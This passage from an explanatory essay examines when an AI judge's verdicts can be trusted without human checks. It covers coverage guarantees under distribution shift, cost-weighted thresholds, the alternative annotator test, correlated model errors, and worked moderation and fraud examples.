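The method allows only the groups' shares to change. It estimates them from unlabelled cases, and it keeps a label if at least one set of shares within the margin of error would justify keeping it.

In 336 simulated changes of mix, the share of sets containing the true label fell below 90 percent 13 times with the new method and 44 times with the ordinary method, which ignored the change. The share of cases with a single verdict fell from 34 to 26 percent. Much of the benefit came from caution alone, since the ordinary method with a stricter target failed 16 times at about the same coverage. In 336 real moves between tasks, where the assumptions do not hold, the new method failed 48 times and gave a single verdict on only about 13 percent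 of cases.

The verdicts a company delegates can be less accurate than the 90 percent figure suggests. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so all the errors fall on the cases with a single verdict. In the simulated changes, 2.7 percent of sets missed the true label, so about 11 percent of the single verdicts were wrong. In the real moves, 3.8 percent of sets missed it, and nearly 30 percent of the single verdicts were wrong. The judges were small open models, and fixed rules supplied the true labels.

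Shihab and Afrin also prove that a method can give a single verdict on only a few cases if the right verdicts may change freely. As their proof about calibration showed, it is impossible to tell from unlabelled cases how many of the new answers are correct. To guarantee that at least 90 percent of its sets contain the right verdict, whether all the answers are correct or none are, a method must include "correct" in at least 90 percent of its sets and "incorrect" in at least 90 percent. It can therefore give a single verdict on at most 20 percent of cases. A rule that tossed a coin for each of a random 20 percent of cases and returned both labels for the rest would meet the same guarantee.

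A judge can satisfy any limit on errors by declining to judge almost every case, so a company may also want to set a minimum share of cases that it must decide. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied when a system can guarantee both after the mix of inputs changes. They worked on question answering, but the same mathematics applies to an AI judge. They assume that the right verdict on each input stays the same and that no kind of input becomes more than a fixed number of times as common as before. They prove that, even under these assumptions, no amount of data is enough for a method that has to work for every such change without knowing which one occurred.

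Like Shihab and Afrin, they get stronger results by assuming that only the shares of known groups have changed. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method could guarantee both an error limit and a minimum coverage in 583 when given the true change, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change from data. None of its guarantees were false. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method gave no guarantee. A later analysis suggested that no threshold would have met both requirements.

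### Unequal costs of error

A single tolerance treats all disagreements alike and ignores the cost of a human check. Suppose a check costs $2, a missed harmful message costs $100 and a false alarm costs $4. If p is the probability that a message is harmful, passing it costs 100p on average, flagging it costs 4(1 − p), and having a person check it costs 2. The cheapest policy is to

- pass the message if p is below 0.02,
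- flag it if p is above 0.50,
- have a person check it otherwise.

The judge therefore needs to be 98 percent sure that a message is harmless to pass it, but only 50 percent sure that a message is harmful to flag it. If a missed harmful message cost $10, 80 percent certainty would be enough to pass a message.

An average disagreement rate can also hide cases that cost less to check than to delegate. If every wrong verdict costs $20 and a check costs $2, delegation saves money only for cases with a disagreement rate below 10 percent. In the example with 500 cases, the rate among all 340 cases with a confidence of at least 0.80 is 8.2 percent, which is below that threshold. But the 60 cases between 0.80 and 0.85 contain 11 disagreements, so delegating them would cost $220, while checking them would cost $120. To minimise cost, the company should look at the disagreement rate in each band of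 confidence.

These calculations assume the judge's confidence is a true probability, which it often isn't, especially when the kind of case changes. A safer approach is to run the threshold algorithm separately for passes and flags, with a tolerance of 2 percent for passes and 50 percent for flags. The stricter tolerance requires more labels. To show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of the judge's confident passes are harmful, people would have to check at least 114 of them and find none harmful.

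## Whether a high score justifies delegating untested cases

Selective evaluation can limit the errors on cases from the same population as the calibration set. Many developers rely on something simpler. They find that a judge agrees with people often enough on a test set, then let its verdicts stand on cases that nobody will check. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.
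2. The tested cases represent the cases that the judge will decide.
3. Agreement with people is the right standard for those cases.
4. The cost of the remaining errors is acceptable.

An agreement rate is evidence of how well a judge performs only on the kinds of cases tested. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used GPT-5-nano to judge whether a model's answer was better than a reference answer. On questions about engineering and cooking, the judge agreed with people 62 to 80 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 69 to 77 percent of the time. Each topic had 60 items and three annotators. With 60 items, a 70 percent agreement rate between the judge and one person has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the judge could be clearly worse than a person. The researchers also used the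 judge to compare summaries, a task they had not validated it on. It may have done that well, but its agreement with people on the engineering and cooking questions doesn't establish that.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replaced this informal comparison with a statistical test. It needs a random sample of cases, usually 50 to 100, and at least three people to label them. The researchers set aside each person in turn and ask whether the model or that person better matches the others:

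1. On each case, compute the share of the other people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Let f be the share of cases on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and h the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether f is greater than h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.

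The test statistic is

t = (h − f − ε) / (s / √n),

where n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. Suppose the model matches the others better than the person on 10 of 100 cases, worse on 14 and equally well on 76. Then f is 0.86, h is 0.90 and the standard error is about 0.049. With ε at 0.2, t is −3.3, which is strong evidence that the model is good enough. With ε at 0.1, t is only −1.2, and the model fails.

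The researchers repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. A model passes overall if it passes against at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They tried up to six models on each of ten datasets, with these results for basic prompts on six of them:

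| Task | Allowance (ε) | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

With better prompts, two models also passed on the summaries, but none passed on MT-Bench, despite the high agreement Zheng and colleagues found there. The MT-Bench failures don't show that the models were worse than people, because Calderon and colleagues had only about 82 labels per expert and two experts per conversation on average, too few to show much about small differences.

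The results depend heavily on ε. Nearly every model passed on every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Because ε reflects the cost of human labels, the test is most lenient when the annotators are experts, and people often use experts because mistakes would have serious consequences. To allow for this, Calderon and colleagues let researchers consider the consequences of mistakes when choosing ε, and suggest that a model in a high-stakes field should have to pass against more than half of the annotators. A developer who uses the recommended values would miss both adjustments.

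Lopsided base rates are a problem for this test too. When people rated whether summaries were consistent with their source, they gave the top score 89 percent of the time. Mistral-7B also gave mostly top scores, so it passed on this question, but it passed on no other. Across all the questions about summaries, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

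### What passing the test permits

If a model passes, a researcher can use it in place of one annotator from a particular group on cases like those in the sample. Passing on one question does not justify using the model for other questions about the same material. On the skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Calderon and colleagues advise testing every domain separately and reporting how many the model passes.

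A pass also doesn't show that the model can replace a whole panel. Suppose three people are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time is more accurate than any one of them, but a company that replaced the panel with it would get more wrong verdicts.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor that works even if different people label different cases. It repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement within the group changes. The model passes if the researchers can be confident that disagreement rises by less than a tenth. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, agreement has to stay above 0.56 after the model's label replaces a human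 one.

One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35 percent. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 47 percent. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets. On one of those four, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one human label with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

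Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, the most of any model. If the 20 were a random sample of tasks, the 95 percent interval for its pass rate on new tasks would run from about 58 to 92 percent. That is a good reason to try the model on a new task, but not to skip testing it there. According to Omar and colleagues, the test often needs only about 100 cases.

### Many rules fit the same verdicts

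A high score can't show which rule a judge follows. Suppose a judge is checking whether a chatbot's answers about refunds are correct. It might accept answers that follow the company's refund policy, or it might accept answers that quote it. If every correct answer in the test quotes the policy and no incorrect one does, both rules give a perfect score. The rules will give different verdicts when a chatbot quotes the policy but misapplies it.

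An AI judge might check whether an answer applies the policy correctly, or only whether it quotes the policy. If both rules give the same verdict on every test case, adding more cases of that kind won't show which one the judge uses. A developer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the better rule should still have odds of 4 to 1 after ten thousand verdicts that match the human ones. A dozen answers that quote the policy but misapply it would settle the question. A tester who can think of a plausible shortcut should therefore write cases on which it fails.

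Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally good test results can behave very differently in use, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that developers can't use results in one domain to determine which model will do best in another without making further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result about calibration on unlabelled cases.

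Extrapolating from a high score to untested cases can be reasonable, since people also extrapolate from limited evidence. But it has to be justified by evidence other than the score, such as how closely the untested cases resemble the tested ones or how the AI judge has performed on other tasks.

The old score may be inflated if the test cases and their human labels were in the model's training data. Calderon and colleagues mention this risk for well-known public sets such as MT-Bench. A developer can avoid it by testing on private cases or cases written after the model's training ended.

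### Whether people are the right standard

Human agreement is the right standard almost by definition for some questions, such as which of two answers a company's customers would prefer. When the question is whether a proof is valid, people's verdicts are only evidence, and an AI judge that correctly spots an error they missed will have a lower agreement score as a result. Safety, medical and moral questions often fall somewhere in between.

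Comparing a model with human labels cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the people share. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their test. A model can also pass by doing better than careless annotators. Even random labels can pass when agreement among the annotators is close to zero, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when that agreement is at least 0.2.

A judge that matches people in general can also fail to match some of them. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible score in their test. Omar and colleagues looked for this effect in DICES-350, a set of conversations that people from 13 overlapping demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings. When they required a pass within every group, only Gemma 3 12B passed, and the other three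 failed among Latinx annotators. A company that serves all these groups would need to decide whose verdicts count before it could say whether its judge was good enough.

### Errors that repeat

When a hundred people share a job, their biases partly cancel. Suppose each reviewer's acceptance rate differs from the correct one by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a hundred reviewers each decide an equal share of the cases, the overall rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a single model with the same typical bias decides every case, the standard deviation is still 5 points.

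Adding more models helps less than adding independent judges would, because the models' errors are correlated. By the calculation used earlier for several verdicts on one answer, n judges with an average error correlation of r are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families on tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. On three datasets, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. Kohli's corresponding figures for people were 4.0 to 5.8. On one dataset, all nine models mislabeled the same 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

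This comparison somewhat favors people because the correct label was the majority vote of 100 human annotators. A mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

Newer models make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors are shared between models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a newer version of RewardBench. The three models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, compared with an average of 66 percent for five small open models. But although the three came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

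Repeated errors are at least easier to fix. If a company discovers that its AI judge rejects every answer written in a certain dialect, it can change the instructions and rerun the affected cases in a day. Finding and correcting the same bias in a hundred human reviewers would take much longer. But until someone notices the error, people who write in that dialect have no chance of getting a different reviewer.

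### Using model labels in research

Researchers face a version of this problem when they have a model label thousands of texts and then study the labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue in *Large Language Models* that replacing human labels with a model's gives valid results in every possible study only if the model reproduces the human labels everywhere. High accuracy is not enough, because the model's errors may be related to what the researcher is studying.

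For example, suppose a researcher wants to know which of two parties proposes more health legislation. Each party has proposed 1,000 bills, of which 200 concern health. A model labels 92 percent of the 2,000 bills correctly, and all 160 of its errors are other bills that it labels as health bills:

| Where the errors fall | Party A's health bills, by the model's labels | Party B's health bills, by the model's labels |
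|---|---|---|
| 80 on each party's bills | 28% | 28% |
| All 160 on party B's bills | 20% | 36% |

The model's accuracy is the same in both rows, but in the second row the researcher would report a 16-point difference that does not exist.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of the texts. The researcher uses the sample to estimate how far the model's labels differ from the human ones for each party, then subtracts the difference. In simulations, Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly drew 5,000 real bills from the US Congress and used human labels for 250 of them. The corrected confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the uncorrected ones often missed it. The corrected estimates were also more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 gave similar results.

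Their other condition, for researchers who use a model to predict an outcome, is that having seen the texts in training must not raise the model's score. Given a short description of a bill, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether the House of Representatives had passed it 91.2 percent of the time. It could also complete 344 of the descriptions word for word from the first half, so it had probably seen them before. The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House, and a model that always predicted failure would have been right 92.6 percent of the time.

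### When fresh human labels cancel the saving

A judge may seem pointless if every new use of it needs new human labels. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about moral psychology. Suppose a model gives a surprising verdict on a scenario that no person has judged. The verdict might reveal something about people, or the model might have reacted to an irrelevant feature of the text. Researchers can find out only by asking people. Harding and colleagues accept that a model's verdict can slightly change what a researcher expects, but they add that "not all useful evidence is admissible scientific evidence." They also point out that moral views change, so even an accurate model would need regular comparison with people.

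Schröder and colleagues conclude that a researcher who has to collect human data for validation could simply use that data. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no feasible procedure can produce, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. The proof matters less for delegation, because a company only needs a judge that makes few serious errors on the inputs it receives.

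How much human labelling an AI judge saves depends mainly on how many similar cases each human label can support. A psychologist with 30 new scenarios would need people to judge most of them, leaving few for a model. A company with a million similar messages can have people label a random 500 and leave the other 99.95 percent to the judge. Jessica Hullman's *Validating language models as study participants* reports that adding simulated participants to human experiments has so far helped at most about as much as recruiting 15 percent more people, even when the simulated participants far outnumbered the human ones. Hullman expects larger gains from using models to label texts, because people's answers in experiments are usually noisier than their labels.

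Harding and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing for small studies of new questions, which is what they wrote about. It is much weaker for a company that makes the same kind of decision many times, as long as the company takes a new sample when the cases or the human standards change.

### Trusting a new person on the same evidence

People also get jobs after limited tests of their judgment. A company might hire a content moderator who gave the right verdict on 92 of 100 sample messages, then let that person judge thousands more. If 100 cases are enough for a person, it seems unfair to insist on testing a model on more.

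One difference is that the company knows more about the new moderator than about a model before the test. The moderator has lived among other people, knows what an insult feels like and can usually understand the purpose of a rule. Because of that shared experience, a moderator who agrees with colleagues on the sample messages likely does so for similar reasons. In the refund example, a developer might start by giving a model odds of 4 to 1 of following the better rule and a trained employee odds of 99 to 1, so the same test score would leave the two with different odds.

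Ludwig and colleagues describe experiments in which people expected a language model that does well on one task to do well on whatever a person with that skill could do. This expectation was often wrong. For example, one model could reliably work out (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Schröder and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models that are now old on reworded moral scenarios.

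However, shared experience is a weaker guarantee than it seems. The three Thai bar examiners shared a profession and a rulebook, yet one of them read the rules differently from the others. Experience also varies between people, so a moderator from Berlin may be a worse judge of Swahili insults than a model that was trained on a great deal of Swahili. Models also have something in common with people, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about why rules exist.

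Stronger models have also closed much of the gap on some difficult tests, such as JudgeBench, but progress on one kind of case doesn't always carry over to another. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were 26 points more accurate than the small open models on RewardBench, but only 6 points more accurate on a set of safety comparisons, where the leading models were right 71 percent of the time.

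People's shared background gives better grounds for trusting a new person than a new model on cases that are unusual in form but familiar from ordinary life. The advantage is smaller when the task needs specialist knowledge or when people from different backgrounds disagree. A company can measure the advantage by giving a newly trained person and a model the same ordinary and odd cases, then comparing how far each one's agreement with experienced staff falls on the odd ones.

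The other difference is scale. A new moderator might decide 200 cases a day, with colleagues nearby who notice mistakes, while a model might decide a million. The fair equivalent of a probation period would be to give the model a small share of the cases and have people check a random sample of its verdicts. If people check 50 verdicts a week, they should find about 16 disagreements in four weeks when agreement is 92 percent, and about 40 if it has fallen to 80 percent, so they would notice the drop within a month. They would probably not notice a failure on a kind of case that makes up 0.1 percent of the total, because a year of checks would include only two or three examples.

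### The available alternative

A judge that makes many mistakes may still be better than what would happen without it. The screening judge described earlier flags 10,800 messages from a log of 100,000, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the company can afford to have people read only 1,000 messages, a random selection from the whole log would contain about 10 harmful ones, while a random selection from the flagged messages would contain about 83.

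The company gets this benefit while delegating only one final decision to the judge, which is to leave the other messages unread, and nobody would have read those anyway. If the company also hid every flagged message automatically, it would stop 900 harmful messages but hide 9,900 harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrongly hidden message does, which agreement rates don't measure.

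### One score and three decisions

Suppose an AI judge and a person agree on 92 percent of 500 random cases, two people also agree on 92 percent, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 0.92. Whether these figures justify delegating untested cases to the judge depends on the decision.

A developer wants to know which of two chatbots gives acceptable answers more often. In truth, 80 percent of A's answers and 75 percent of B's are acceptable. The judge's individual errors matter little here because they largely average out, and the developer can correct a wrong ranking later. If the judge treats both chatbots alike, A will appear to lead by 4.2 percentage points instead of 5, so the ranking will still be correct.

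The danger is that the judge treats the two chatbots unequally. If it accepts more than about 25 percent of B's bad answers, instead of 8 percent, B will come out ahead. The judge would still agree with people on 88 percent of B's answers, so the problem would be easy to miss in an overall score. The developer can reasonably let the judge grade individual answers, but should have people label a sample from each chatbot. If each sample includes 100 bad answers, a difference between 8 and 25 percent would normally be obvious.

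**Screening posts with a right of appeal.** A website uses the AI judge to remove harmful posts, and authors can appeal to a person. Of 10,000 posts, 500 are harmful. The judge removes 460 of those and wrongly removes 760 harmless ones. If half of the wronged authors appeal and the reviewers decide correctly, 380 harmless posts return to the site, and the share of correct final decisions rises from 92 to about 96 percent.

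Appeals don't help with the 40 harmful posts that the judge missed, so the website also needs to check a random sample of the posts it leaves up. The false alarms may also mostly affect a few people. If half of the false alarms are posts in a dialect that accounts for 5 percent of the harmless posts, the judge would be removing 80 percent of the harmless posts in that dialect.

The appeals have to go to a person. A second leading model would repeat about 60 percent of the judge's mistakes if its errors were as strongly correlated with the judge's as those Hossain and colleagues measured. Delegation is defensible with human appeals, a quick response and separate checks for each dialect, because most of the errors that hurt authors are visible to them and reversible.

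A bank wants the judge to identify fraudulent accounts and close them permanently, with no appeal. Of 100,000 accounts, 100 are fraudulent. The judge would close 92 of the fraudulent accounts and 7,992 honest ones, so about 99 percent of the closures would be wrong. Monitoring would reveal these errors only after customers had lost their accounts.

Even the figure of 92 fraudulent accounts is uncertain. A random test of 500 accounts has a 61 percent chance of containing no fraud, and the bank would need about 110 known cases of fraud to estimate sensitivity to within 5 points. The bank should not delegate this decision. Once it has tested the judge on enough fraudulent accounts to know how many the judge misses, it could have people review only the 8,084 accounts that the judge flags, which is a twelfth of the work of reviewing them all.
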